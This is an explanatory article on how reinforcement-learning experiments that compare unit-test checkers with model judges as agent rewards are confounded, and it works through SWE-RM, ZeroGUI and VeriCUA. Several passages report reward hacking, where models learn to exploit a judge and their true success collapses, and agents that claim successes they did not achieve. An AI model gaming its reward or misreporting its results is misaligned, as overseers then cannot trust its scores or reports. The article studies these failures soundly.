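# Confounds in experiments that compare programmatic and judged rewards for training agents

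## The two kinds of reward and what a comparison tries to isolate

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in a software environment by editing files, calling tools, or clicking and typing in an app. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks the result, such as a unit test, or from a second model that reads a record of the attempt and grades it.

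Since 2025, several research groups have trained agents with programmatic rewards and with judged rewards and published the scores side by side. Often we can't safely conclude that the better agent had the better reward, because the two agents also differ in the tasks they trained on, the number of attempts they made, or the grader that scored them at the end. Knowing how a reward changes the model helps show how much these differences can matter.

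### From rollouts to an update

Supervised training uses examples prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning the model must first generate its own training data, which changes the whole training loop, as *Agent-R1* (2025), a paper on a software framework for training agents, explains. *RollArt* (2025), a paper on computing infrastructure for this training, divides the loop into three stages: the model interacts with many copies of an environment, a reward function scores what it did, and an optimizer uses the scores to change the model's weights. The loop then repeats with the changed model.

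Suppose the task is "book a ride from the hotel to the airport, with a stop at the pharmacy". The agent receives screenshots of a ride-hailing app and can tap and type. One complete attempt, from the opening screen until the agent stops, is a rollout. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes the typical reward as 1 for a completed task and 0 for every intermediate step, over rollouts of 50 to 200 steps. The model therefore has to learn about every action in the rollout from a single number at the end.

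Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for turning those numbers into an update. It scores each rollout against the others that the model made on the same task. With a group of eight rollouts it works like this:

1. The current model attempts the ride task eight times. The rollouts differ because the model picks its actions with some randomness.
2. The reward function scores each one. Say three rollouts book the right ride and get 1, and five fail and get 0.
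3. The trainer computes the group's mean, 3/8 = 0.375, and its standard deviation, √(3 × 5)/8 ≈ 0.484.
4. It subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$. Each success gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 and each failure gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77.
5. The optimizer makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. In the standard version a cap limits how far one update can move these probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

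Real training runs repeat this over many tasks at once. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on training a reasoning model, each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 in total.

Adding the same amount to all eight rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. A grader that is equally generous to every rollout therefore does no harm, and only errors that differ between rollouts of the same task can distort training.

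The other property is that a group gives no training signal when all its rollouts get the same reward, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success on the task and $G$ is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, the probability is under 1% for a task the agent solves half the time and 66% for a task it solves 5% of the time. With sixteen rollouts, the 66% falls to 44%. The number of rollouts therefore affects which tasks an agent can learn from, whatever the reward.

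### One ride, three rewards

A programmatic reward is computed by code, called a checker, that inspects the result. For the ride, a checker would open the app's booking record and test whether a confirmed order exists, whether it starts at the hotel and ends at the airport, and whether the pharmacy is the only listed stop. It returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Checkers can also give partial credit. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted sums for this. For an order of a beef burger without onions, half the reward can depend on the burger being in the cart and half on the absence of onion.

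A judged reward comes from a judge, which is a language model or a vision-language model (one that also takes images as input). The judge receives the instruction and the record of the rollout and returns a verdict or a score. Some developers prompt an existing model, and others train one as a judge. In the ride task, the judge would get the screenshots. If the last one shows a confirmed car to the airport, the judge may well pass the rollout even though the agent chose the wrong pharmacy on an earlier screen. Cao and colleagues found this kind of error in a ride booking, where a vision-language model missed a wrong intermediate stop that a check on the app's internal state caught.

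A hybrid reward combines programmatic and judged rewards, either by averaging them or by having the judge handle whatever the code can't. *ClawGym* (2026), a framework that generates office-type tasks for agents, pairs code checks with written rubrics for qualities that are hard to verify deterministically. For tasks that change data, *Fara-1.5* (2026), on training computer-use agents, uses code to compute which database rows changed and a language model to decide whether those are exactly the intended changes.

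Suppose that of eight rollouts of the ride task, three book correctly, two book with the wrong stop and three never book anything. Suppose also that the judge misses the wrong stops, and that the hybrid reward is the plain average of the checker's and judge's scores. The figures below are calculated using GRPO's arithmetic and are not experimental results.

| What the rollout did | Rollouts | Checker: reward → advantage | Judge: reward → advantage | Hybrid: reward → advantage |
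|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ride | 3 | 1 → +1.29 | 1 → +0.77 | 1 → +1.15 |
| Wrong stop | 2 | 0 → −0.77 | 1 → +0.77 | 0.5 → 0 |
| No booking | 3 | 0 → −0.77 | 0 → −1.29 | 0 → −1.15 |

The checker pushes the model away from the wrong stop, the judge pushes it toward the wrong stop as strongly as toward the right one, and under this hybrid the wrong-stop rollouts have no effect. The judge's update is still useful because it teaches the agent to finish a booking. The judge's errors do more harm on hard tasks. If all eight rollouts fail, the checker gives each a zero and the group produces no update, but a judge that wrongly passes one gives it an advantage of +2.65 and pushes the model toward a failure.

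The checker can still be wrong, because it tests only what its programmer thought to test. If the agent cancels an existing reservation while making the new one, a checker that reads only the new booking will pass it, while a judge with the full set of screenshots might fail it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives a similar example in which an agent asked for the shortest walking route could earn credit for a driving route if the evaluator checks only the waypoints.

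### Why developers want to know

Many tasks don't come with a good checker, which makes the choice between programmatic and judged rewards more pressing. Cao and colleagues trained on mini-apps inside the Chinese service WeChat, where the live apps don't expose their internal state, so a checker can't look up a booking record, for example. Where a checker is possible, someone has to write it. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on another computer-use agent, extra checks take a lot of work because each must fit its own task and tell correct results from plausible mistakes. Hu and colleagues think that rule-based rewards become impractical to write as environments grow more complex. Interviewees also told Epoch AI, a research institute, that models find ways to game graders and that it is hard to add tasks without losing quality.

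The cost of writing programmatic checkers may be falling. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports a cost of 0.93 to 1.01 US dollars per accepted task for a pipeline in which language models write both the task and its Python checker. However, its 94.5% success rate counts checkers that run, and a checker can run and still reward a wrong result.

A judge also has costs and risks. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task. It still used them for general requests, where no rule could determine what a helpful answer is. Most agent developers face a similar decision, and they need experiments that estimate how much success they give up, if any, by using a judge instead of a checker.

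### The quantity to estimate

The word "success" needs care here because neither reward is what the developer cares about. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats rule-based rewards, trained reward models and prompted judges alike as proxies for a true reward that nobody can access directly during training. A proxy can diverge badly from the true reward. In one run, a small model trained on school mathematics problems with a judge's reward learned to exploit the judge, and its true reward collapsed.

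So let $S$ be an agent's true success rate, the probability that it really completes a task from the test set, right pharmacy included. A head-to-head study trains at least two agents, each under its own conditions. Each of these training conditions is an arm. The study should estimate

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{checker}}] - \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{judge}}],$$

where the two arms have the same starting model, tasks, environment and training settings, and differ only in the reward. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training seeds. A training seed is the random starting point of a run, and it affects which tasks come first and which actions the model happens to try. Two runs with the same reward and different seeds yield somewhat different agents, so a gap between one run of each arm mixes the effect of the reward with luck.

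Two arms that "differ only in the reward" can be matched on either the number of rollouts or the money spent. With equal rollouts, $\Delta$ compares the quality of the two training signals. With equal spending, it compares how much success each reward produces for the same money, so an expensive judge could do better in the first comparison and worse in the second. Either comparison is reasonable, as long as the study makes clear which one it used.

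Any such experiment needs tasks that have a checker, so that the judge can be compared with it, but developers mostly want judges for tasks that have no checker. Even a perfect estimate of $\Delta$ therefore has to be extrapolated to the tasks where it would be most useful.

A confound is anything other than the reward that differs between the arms and could produce the difference in results. Suppose a team can't read the live ride-hailing app's booking records, so it builds a replica with a checker inside and trains agent A there. It trains agent B in the live app with a judge. On 100 test rides, A succeeds 60 times and B 50 times. The checker might explain the ten-point gap, but so might the environment, because the replica never times out or shows a pop-up. The replica also runs faster, so A may have made twice as many rollouts as B. A third agent, trained in the replica with the judge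 and as many rollouts as A, would help separate these explanations. If it succeeded 58 times, the reward would account for about two of the ten points, and the environment and extra rollouts for the other eight. Confounds can also hide a real difference.

### Four recurring confounds

**Tasks with checkers differ from tasks without.** Checkers exist where a result is definite and a program can read it, and those tasks may be easier to learn from under any reward. *Fara-1.5* uses a judge to score attempts on live websites, but scores attempts in synthetic environments with the database comparison or a match to a reference answer. Agents trained on the two groups would differ in all their training tasks as well as in their reward.

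**Unequal compute and rollouts.** Rollouts use most of the compute in agent training. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on software repair tasks, they took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many processors as the weight updates had. Judging can add a lot more compute. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026), for example, makes tens of tool and model calls per rollout. Arms with equal compute budgets may therefore complete very different numbers of rollouts.

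**Judge overlap.** Researchers sometimes train, tune or select the judge on the same tasks that later test the agent, or on labels from the grader used in that test. For example, a ride judge tuned on the test checker's verdicts learns that checker's standard for a correct booking, including its quirks. The judged arm then benefits from information about the test that a developer without a checker would not have.

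**The choice of success measure.** The success measure is the grader that decides, after training, whether an agent solved a test task. If the judge from training also does the final grading, the agent that learned to book the wrong stop gets full credit for it. If the training checker does the final grading, the checker arm is favored. The number of attempts a study counts can also reverse a ranking. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k, while one that solves every task 40% of the time scores 40% on Pass@1 and about 87% on Pass@4.

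## Unit tests against a trained judge for software agents: SWE-RM

Software repair suits programmatic rewards well because many code repositories already come with tests. The agent gets a repository and a bug description, edits the files and submits a patch. The checker then runs fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained agents with this reward, with a judge's reward and with a hybrid of the two. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks that human reviewers checked, the hybrid scored three points higher than the tests alone, while the judge alone did about as well as the tests alone. Their abstract credits the judge with the three-point gain, which makes it sound as if the judge alone beat the tests.

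### Building the judge

Shum and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, ran two Qwen3-Coder models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on repair tasks from four public collections (SWE-Gym, SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and *SWE-rebench*, which alone holds over 21,000 Python tasks). This produced more than 400,000 rollouts of up to 100 steps each, of which about 100,000 were usable. They labeled each rollout resolved or unresolved using the task's fail-to-pass tests. They dropped every task that no rollout had solved, since those tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions.

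The judge itself is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that activates about 3 billion of them at a time. It reads the whole rollout and the final patch and answers yes or no to the question of whether the agent resolved the issue. The reward comes from the probabilities behind that answer. If $\ell_y$ and $\ell_n$ are the log-probabilities of yes and no, the score is

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{e^{\ell_y} + e^{\ell_n}},$$

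a number between 0 and 1. A judge that thinks yes three times as likely as no gives 0.75.

A judge like this can also help after training. The agent attempts a task 32 times and submits the attempt the judge scores highest, a practice known as test-time scaling. This raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. These gains involve no reinforcement learning, so they aren't evidence of which reward trains a better agent.

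### Four arms and one formula

In the training experiment, every arm started from the same model, again Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the team had first fine-tuned on its own collection of agent rollouts. The training tasks came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, and the agent made 16 rollouts per task. The optimizer was GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits each update by the probability of a whole rollout instead of each token. GSPO computes advantages with GRPO's formula, so the same arithmetic applies.

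The arms differed in the reward:

- **Tests only:** the result of the fail-to-pass tests.
- **Judge only:** the score from SWE-RM, the final judge.
- **Hybrid:** the test result and the SWE-RM score added together.
- **Poorly calibrated judge:** the score from a weaker judge that Shum and colleagues trained on 5,000 rollouts.

For the hybrid arm, Shum and colleagues give this formula, where $s$ is the judge's score:

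$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ 0 + s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a rollout that passes the tests never ranks below one that fails them, so the judge mostly affects the order of rollouts with the same outcome. An unfinished rollout can rank above a finished one that fails the tests, but only if the judge scores it more than half a point higher.

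If all 16 rollouts finish and fail, the hybrid reward equals the judge's score, so the hybrid agent gets the same update as the judge-only agent would. The same is true if all 16 pass, because adding one point to every rollout doesn't change the advantages. These are the groups in which the tests alone give no training signal.

### What the three points compare

The paper's scores for the four arms are below, in percent of tasks solved, with the differences calculated from them.

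| Benchmark | Tests only | Judge only | Hybrid | Poorly calibrated judge | Judge minus tests | Hybrid minus tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.8 | no number given | 54.8 | no number given | – | +3.0 |
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 12.0 | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 21.0 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 10.0 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
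| Terminal Bench | 30.0 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 15.0 | +1.3 | +2.5 |

For SWE-bench Verified, the main benchmark, Shum and colleagues report the comparison of judge and tests only as two curves on a chart. They describe the judge-only agent as faster at first and weaker later on, which they attribute to inaccurate scores. On the other four benchmarks, the gap between the judge-only and tests-only agents averages 0.4 points, and the tests-only agent is ahead on SWE-bench Multilingual. That benchmark has 300 tasks, according to SWE-bench, so the tests-only agent solved 100 and the judge-only agent 99. The Terminal Bench scores are all multiples of 1.25 points, which fits a set of 80 tasks. If Terminal Bench does have 80 tasks, the judge-only agent's lead there, its largest on any of the four, is also one task.

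The hybrid's lead on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500, or three points. Each agent made one attempt per task with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, but scores can still vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents on this benchmark ten times each. With greedy decoding, one of them solved anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% of the tasks, and the standard deviation between runs reached 1.8 points. If it was 1.5 points for the agents in SWE-RM, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and two equally good agents would differ by three points or more in about one comparison in six.

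The hybrid agent also came first on the other four benchmarks, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain its whole lead. Training noise is harder to rule out. The paper mentions no repeated training runs, and the same trained agent was presumably evaluated on all five benchmarks, so a lucky seed would raise its scores on all of them. The near-tie between the judge and the unit tests is uncertain for the same reason, since a second pair of training runs could plausibly put either one ahead by a couple of points.

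### The penalty for unfinished runs

Even with many seeds, the gap between the hybrid and tests-only arms might not measure the judge's contribution, because the hybrid reward also includes a half-point penalty for unfinished rollouts. Shum and colleagues describe the tests-only reward as a sparse 0/1 signal that comes exclusively from the test results, which, read literally, means it has no such penalty. The paper's appendix on the reinforcement learning setup doesn't include the reward formula for any arm other than the hybrid.

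The penalty could matter a lot on hard tasks. Suppose eight rollouts all fail, two of them because the agent ran out of steps. With a 0/1 reward, the agent learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, even without a judge, the six finished rollouts get 0 and the two unfinished ones get −0.5. Their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, so the agent learns to finish within the limit. A tests-only arm with the same penalty would show how much of the three-point difference comes from the penalty, and it would be easy to add because it needs no judge.

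### Equal rollouts, unequal information

Shum and colleagues instead attribute the hybrid's advantage to its continuous score, which they argue provides more detail than sparse test results. Their argument is based on a real effect, which means that two arms with the same number of rollouts may not learn from the same amount of data.

Under a 0/1 reward, a group of rollouts produces no update if it is one-sided, meaning that every rollout passes or every rollout fails. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the share of prompts for which rewards vary within the group, which is a useful measure of how much an agent can learn from its rollouts. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight has a 66% chance of being one-sided, so about 34% of groups are informative. The tests-only agent would therefore learn from about 2,700 of 8,000 rollouts on such tasks. With the 16 rollouts per task that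 SWE-RM used, the informative share rises to 56%. At that group size, the share is 15% for tasks that the agent solves 1% of the time and 97% for tasks that it solves 20% of the time.

Informative groups also differ in how large an update they can produce. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that with binary rewards, the spread of rewards within a group limits the size of the GRPO update, and that this limit is highest when half the rollouts succeed. In the 5% example, about 83% of the informative groups have exactly one success. The mean absolute advantage in such a group is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group.

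A continuous judge score almost never gives all the rollouts in a group exactly the same value, so practically every group produces an update, though not necessarily a good one. Suppose that eight rollouts all fail and the judge correctly scores them low, giving four of them 0.02, three 0.03 and one 0.07. The mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.016, so the last rollout gets an advantage of +2.53. It would have gotten +2.65 as the group's only success under a 0/1 reward. GRPO therefore turns a trivial difference in score into nearly the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

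This helps only if the 0.07 rollout was closer to a fix. If it found the right file and made a small mistake, the update is useful. If it just ended with a confident summary, the agent learns to write confident summaries. Shum and colleagues trained the judge on yes/no labels, which didn't directly teach it to rank one failure above another. Their accuracy measures compare resolved rollouts with unresolved ones, so they don't test how well the judge ranks failures. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to address the same gap with a model that compares its own rollouts when their test outcomes match.

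How often the agents in SWE-RM faced one-sided groups is unknown. *EP-GRPO* (2026) notes that such groups are most common early in training and on very hard tasks. To avoid them, the DAPO method detects them and samples new ones, while *CodeMidas* (2026), on training coding agents, keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts. Shum and colleagues similarly removed training problems that were too easy or too hard, but they don't report the cutoffs. If the remaining tasks all had success rates between 20% and 80%, at least 97% of the 16-rollout groups would have been informative under the tests alone, and sparsity could explain little of the hybrid's lead. If many had a 5% success rate, sparsity could have had a large effect. Logging the share of one-sided groups in the tests-only arm would have resolved this uncertainty.

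Some evidence links one-sided groups to worse results. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two GRPO variants across training checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. However, a weaker model fails more often anyway, so we would expect a strong correlation even if the wasted groups did no harm.

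### What the judge had learned from the tests

Judge overlap is the other main problem with the design, and it takes several forms here.

The judge's training labels came from fail-to-pass tests, the same kind of test that provides the rival reward, so the judge-only arm trains on a prediction of the test results. The better the judge, the closer the two rewards get, which makes the near-tie less surprising. This also limits what developers without tests can learn from the result, because they couldn't build this judge from their own tasks. They could train a judge on repositories with tests and use it on repositories without them, which seems to me the most useful application of the work, but all the agent's training tasks in the experiment had tests.

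Shum and colleagues hope that the judge can be more accurate than the unit-test labels it learns from. Some tests are too strict or have little to do with the issue, but with enough varied data a model might still learn what a correct fix looks like. That's plausible, since the errors in one task's tests have little to do with those in another's. The experiment can't really check this, though, because unit tests also do the final grading. Auditors have found flaws in the tests of SWE-bench Verified itself, and an agent gets no credit for a correct patch that a faulty test rejects.

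The team also chose the judge's design mainly by performance on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that later tested the agents. It compared five ratios of resolved to unresolved rollouts, five context lengths (how much text the judge can read at once) and ten mixtures of training data. Some of these choices would probably have been the same on any benchmark. Raising the context length from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased the share of rollouts the judge could read in full from 12.5% to 100%, and the success rate with best-of-32 selection from 67.4% to 74.4%. Other choices rested on small differences. With Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a ratio of two resolved rollouts to one unresolved gave 62.0% and a ratio of one to four gave 61.6%, but with Qwen3-Coder-Max the ratio of one to four did better, at 71.8% against 71.0%.

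I would guess this selection added little to the headline number. The judge's four training collections do not include SWE-bench Verified, and a choice among twenty designs can carry only a little information about the benchmark. As a rough check, the hybrid's lead averages 2.2 points on the other four benchmarks, where the paper reports no tuning, compared with 3.0 on SWE-bench Verified. Still, a clean design would have picked the judge on one set of tasks and tested the agents on another.

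The overlap between the judge's and the agent's training data worries me more. The agent trained on SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, and the judge's training data included both. The paper doesn't mention splitting the tasks between them. If the judge and the agent trained on the same tasks, the judge may already have seen labelled successes and failures for the bug the agent is trying to fix, and it could recognize a passing patch from memory. Its scores would then be more accurate during training than on a repository it had never seen. This would inflate the results of the judge-only and hybrid arms on all five benchmarks.

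The paper also omits the compute used to train the agents, though it reports that training the judge took about 20 hours on four nodes of Nvidia H100 processors. The number of rollouts used to train each agent is unclear too. If the batch size of 64 means 64 tasks with 16 rollouts each, the 100 training steps on the paper's chart add up to 102,400 rollouts per arm. If it means 64 rollouts, the total is 6,400. Even by the higher count, building the judge took about four times as many rollouts as training any one agent. The judge can be reused, so it would be unfair to count all of those rollouts against one run, but the tests-only arm might well have improved with some of that compute.

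### Two judges that pick equally well

The most valuable result in SWE-RM compares two early judges with each other, not with unit tests. Verifier A and Verifier B were almost equally good at picking the best of many attempts. But when they were used as rewards, the agent trained with Verifier A improved steadily, while training with Verifier B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

In the conference version of the paper, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) report two more measures for these judges. The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen resolved rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unresolved one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The second is expected calibration error, which sorts rollouts into ten bins by score and takes the average gap between the scores in a bin and the share of its rollouts that were resolved. If only 60% of the rollouts that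 a judge scores at 0.9 were resolved, the gap in that bin is 0.3.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Training rollouts | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Resolved to unresolved | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Models that produced the rollouts | Qwen3-Coder and Claude | Claude only |
| Task collections | several | SWE-rebench only |
| Gain from picking the best attempt | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
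| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Agent's training | steady improvement | collapse |

This makes sense because picking the best of 32 attempts depends only on the top score, while in reinforcement learning every rollout gets a reward, so mistakes in the middle and at the bottom of the ranking also change the agent. A team that selects a judge by its test-time scaling gain, which Shum and colleagues describe as common practice, could therefore end up with a reward that ruins training. The choice of judge can also change the result of any study that compares a judge with a checker. With the poorly calibrated judge, the agent scored between 8 and 15 points below the tests-only agent on the four further benchmarks, so if the study had included only that judge, tests would have appeared to be much the better reward.

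Each verifier apparently trained only one agent, and whether training collapses can depend on the random seed. The table for the four benchmarks has no row for the starting model, so it isn't clear whether the poorly calibrated judge made the agent worse or just taught it less. Shum and colleagues describe this judge as comparable to the good one at picking the best attempt, but they give no number. Their scaling experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because judges trained on fewer than about 5,000 rollouts sometimes got worse at picking as the number of attempts grew.

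It is also unclear whether calibration was the cause. Verifier B is worse on both measures, and its training data differs from Verifier A's in three ways. In the paper's appendix, Shum and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated score biases the update because each rollout's reward multiplies its contribution. Their argument uses a simple training rule without group normalization, and they write that it extends easily to GRPO. I think it extends only in part. Suppose three rollouts of a task have true chances of success of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a judge scores them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Its average error is 0.2, about as bad as Verifier B's. But the scores are evenly spaced in the right order, so after normalization the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, the same as with a perfectly calibrated judge. Calibration errors hurt a judge-only arm when they change the order or relative spacing of the scores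 for rollouts of the same task. In the hybrid arm, the scale of the scores also matters because it sets the judge's weight relative to the test result.

AUC isn't quite the right measure either. The team computed it over all 16,000 rollouts pooled, 32 for each of the 500 tasks. A judge can raise a pooled AUC by scoring rollouts on easy tasks higher, since more of them are resolved, but this doesn't help training because GRPO and GSPO compare rollouts only within a task. An AUC computed for each task and then averaged would be closer to the comparisons used in training.

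An experiment with the existing judges could separate the two explanations. One could rescale Verifier B's scores to match the observed success rates, without changing their order, and train a new agent on the rescaled scores. If training still collapsed, the ranking would be the more likely cause. If training became stable, calibration would have been a large part of the problem, and fixing it would take far fewer resources than training a new judge.

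## Visual judges on desktop tasks: ZeroGUI and VeriCUA

Most desktop tasks, unlike software repair, have no ready-made check, so developers of desktop agents have a stronger reason to use a judge, usually one that looks at screenshots. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained agents this way, and *VeriCUA* (October 2026) did so with a judge that can also click around in the app. Both teams tested their agents with scripted checks.

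Neither team trained an agent on those scripted checks, so we can't use either study to measure how much worse agents do when trained with a judge instead of a checker. Both studies compare judge-trained agents with untrained ones and with agents trained using a different judge. They still provide evidence on which of a judge's mistakes do the most damage, and the later study is a good case for working out what judge overlap means in practice.

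The checks come from XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a virtual computer, each with one script that prepares the starting state and another that checks the result. One instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Epoch AI's *OSWorld* review describes most tasks as realistic but fairly simple, requiring fewer than ten steps. Thirty are impossible by design, and the agent passes by reporting that it can't do them. Many studies drop the eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. The scripts contain errors, and XLANG Lab released a revised version in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), two months after ZeroGUI appeared, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

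### Generated tasks and a judge that votes

OSWorld has no separate training set, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write one. They showed it a screenshot of a random starting state and some example instructions, and asked for ten new tasks at a time. It produced more than 4,000, of which they used 725. One generated task was to raise the playback speed in the VLC video player to 1.5x. Some tasks were deliberately impossible, so that the agent would also practice saying that a task can't be done.

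The paper doesn't identify the source of the example instructions. They most likely come from the test set, since OSWorld offers no other tasks. The prompt asked for tasks similar but not identical to the examples. Removing the examples lowered the agent's score, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a weaker match between the generated tasks and the target ones. So the agent's training tasks may be modeled on the test even before it sees a test task.

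None of the generated tasks has a script, so a judge grades them. It is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision-language model that the team prompted without any further training. Three design choices make it hard to please:

- It sees every screenshot in the rollout, because some tasks only make sense as a change between two states.
- It doesn't see the agent's own comments, because agents sometimes claim a success they didn't achieve.
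- It grades each rollout four times with some randomness, and the reward is 1 only if all four verdicts are "success".

The optimizer is GRPO with groups of 64 rollouts. Like DAPO, it skips tasks where every rollout gets the same reward. If each of the 725 tasks gets one group, the first stage uses about 46,000 rollouts.

In the second stage, the agent trains on OSWorld's test tasks with rewards from the same judge. Yang and colleagues call this test-time training. The agent never receives the scripts' grades, but it does practice each task before being tested on it.

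### What the test tasks contributed

Test-time training is reasonable for someone who wants an agent to do one particular job, since the agent can practice that job many times while a judge grades its attempts. But a score obtained this way doesn't measure how well the agent would do on a job it hadn't practiced. Only the results of the agent trained on generated tasks alone measure that, and Yang and colleagues report them separately.

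The table gives their results for UI-TARS-7B-DPO, the stronger of the two agents they trained. The task counts are converted from the reported percentages, which are averages over four test runs. The counts for impossible tasks are the total minus the feasible tasks solved.

| Training | All 369 tasks | 339 feasible tasks | 30 impossible tasks | Pass@4 | Solved in all 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
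| None | 17.7% (65) | 11.3% (38) | 27 | 25.5% | 9.4% |
| Generated tasks only | 18.2% (67) | 14.7% (50) | 17 | 27.8% | 7.5% |
| Test tasks only | 18.2% (67) | 14.4% (49) | 18 | 26.4% | 8.6% |
| Both stages | 20.2% (75) | 15.8% (54) | 21 | 28.0% | 9.6% |

The paper reports a 14% relative improvement for the full method, or about nine tasks. Training on generated tasks alone accounts for only two of them. The agent gains the other seven after it also practices on the test tasks.

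The first stage looks better on the feasible tasks alone. The agent solved about 12 more of them after training on generated tasks, and the second stage added only four. The total barely moved because the agent also got worse at recognizing impossible tasks, from 27 of 30 to 17. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge may lack the software knowledge needed to recognize impossible requests, or that its false positives may have made the agent overconfident. Either way, the judged reward taught the agent to complete more tasks and to attempt tasks it should have refused.

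The last two columns show that training on generated tasks raised the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts, but lowered the share that it solved every time. Adding the test tasks barely changed the first share and raised the second by 2.1 points. As we'd expect from rehearsal, the agent became more reliable on tasks that it could already solve some of the time.

The other gains are smaller in absolute terms. Aguvis-7B, the weaker agent, went from 3.0% to 4.1% after the first stage and 4.9% after the second. The paper calls this a 63% improvement, but it amounts to seven more tasks, four of them from the first stage. On AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks, UI-TARS completed one more task after training on generated tasks and about one and a half more after the second stage. Each score comes from four test runs, which capture variation in testing but not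 in training, and the paper doesn't report repeating the training with other seeds.

### False positives and false negatives

Yang and colleagues also ran one of the few training experiments that change only the judge. They labeled a set of rollouts by hand and measured each judge's precision (the share of its passes that were real successes) and recall (the share of real successes it passed). They then trained an agent with each judge and tested the agents on Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and VLC, three apps from OSWorld.

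To make the errors easier to compare, the two middle columns below convert precision and recall into mistakes per 100 real successes.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Successes missed | Failures passed | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots, one verdict | 53.7% | 61.7% | 38 | 53 | 25.6% |
| Same, plus the agent's comments | 44.3% | 74.5% | 26 | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, four votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 49 | 32 | 27.2% |

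The agent's comments made the judge much more lenient. It passed more of the real successes, but it also passed 94 failures for every 100 of those successes, and it trained the worst of the three agents. The voting judge missed almost half the real successes but trained the best agent. A fourth judge, given only the final screenshot, had low precision and recall and also led to a weak agent. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

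They may well be right, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The voting judge also made the fewest mistakes in total, about 81 per 100 real successes, against 91 for the single verdict and 119 for the judge that read the comments. The three agents would therefore finish in the same order even if every mistake did equal harm. A better test would use two judges that make the same number of mistakes, one mostly too strict and the other mostly too lenient. The differences are also small. A gap of 1.6 points would be only about six tasks on the full 369-task benchmark, and these three apps are just part of it.

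The arithmetic of GRPO gives some independent support for this. If the judge misses the only success in a group of 64, the trainer skips the task and the agent learns nothing from it. If the judge wrongly passes one rollout in a group of 64 failures, that rollout gets an advantage of √63, or about +7.9, three times what a lone false positive gets in a group of eight. UI-TARS solved only 11% of the feasible tasks before training, so it probably met many tasks where all or nearly all rollouts failed.

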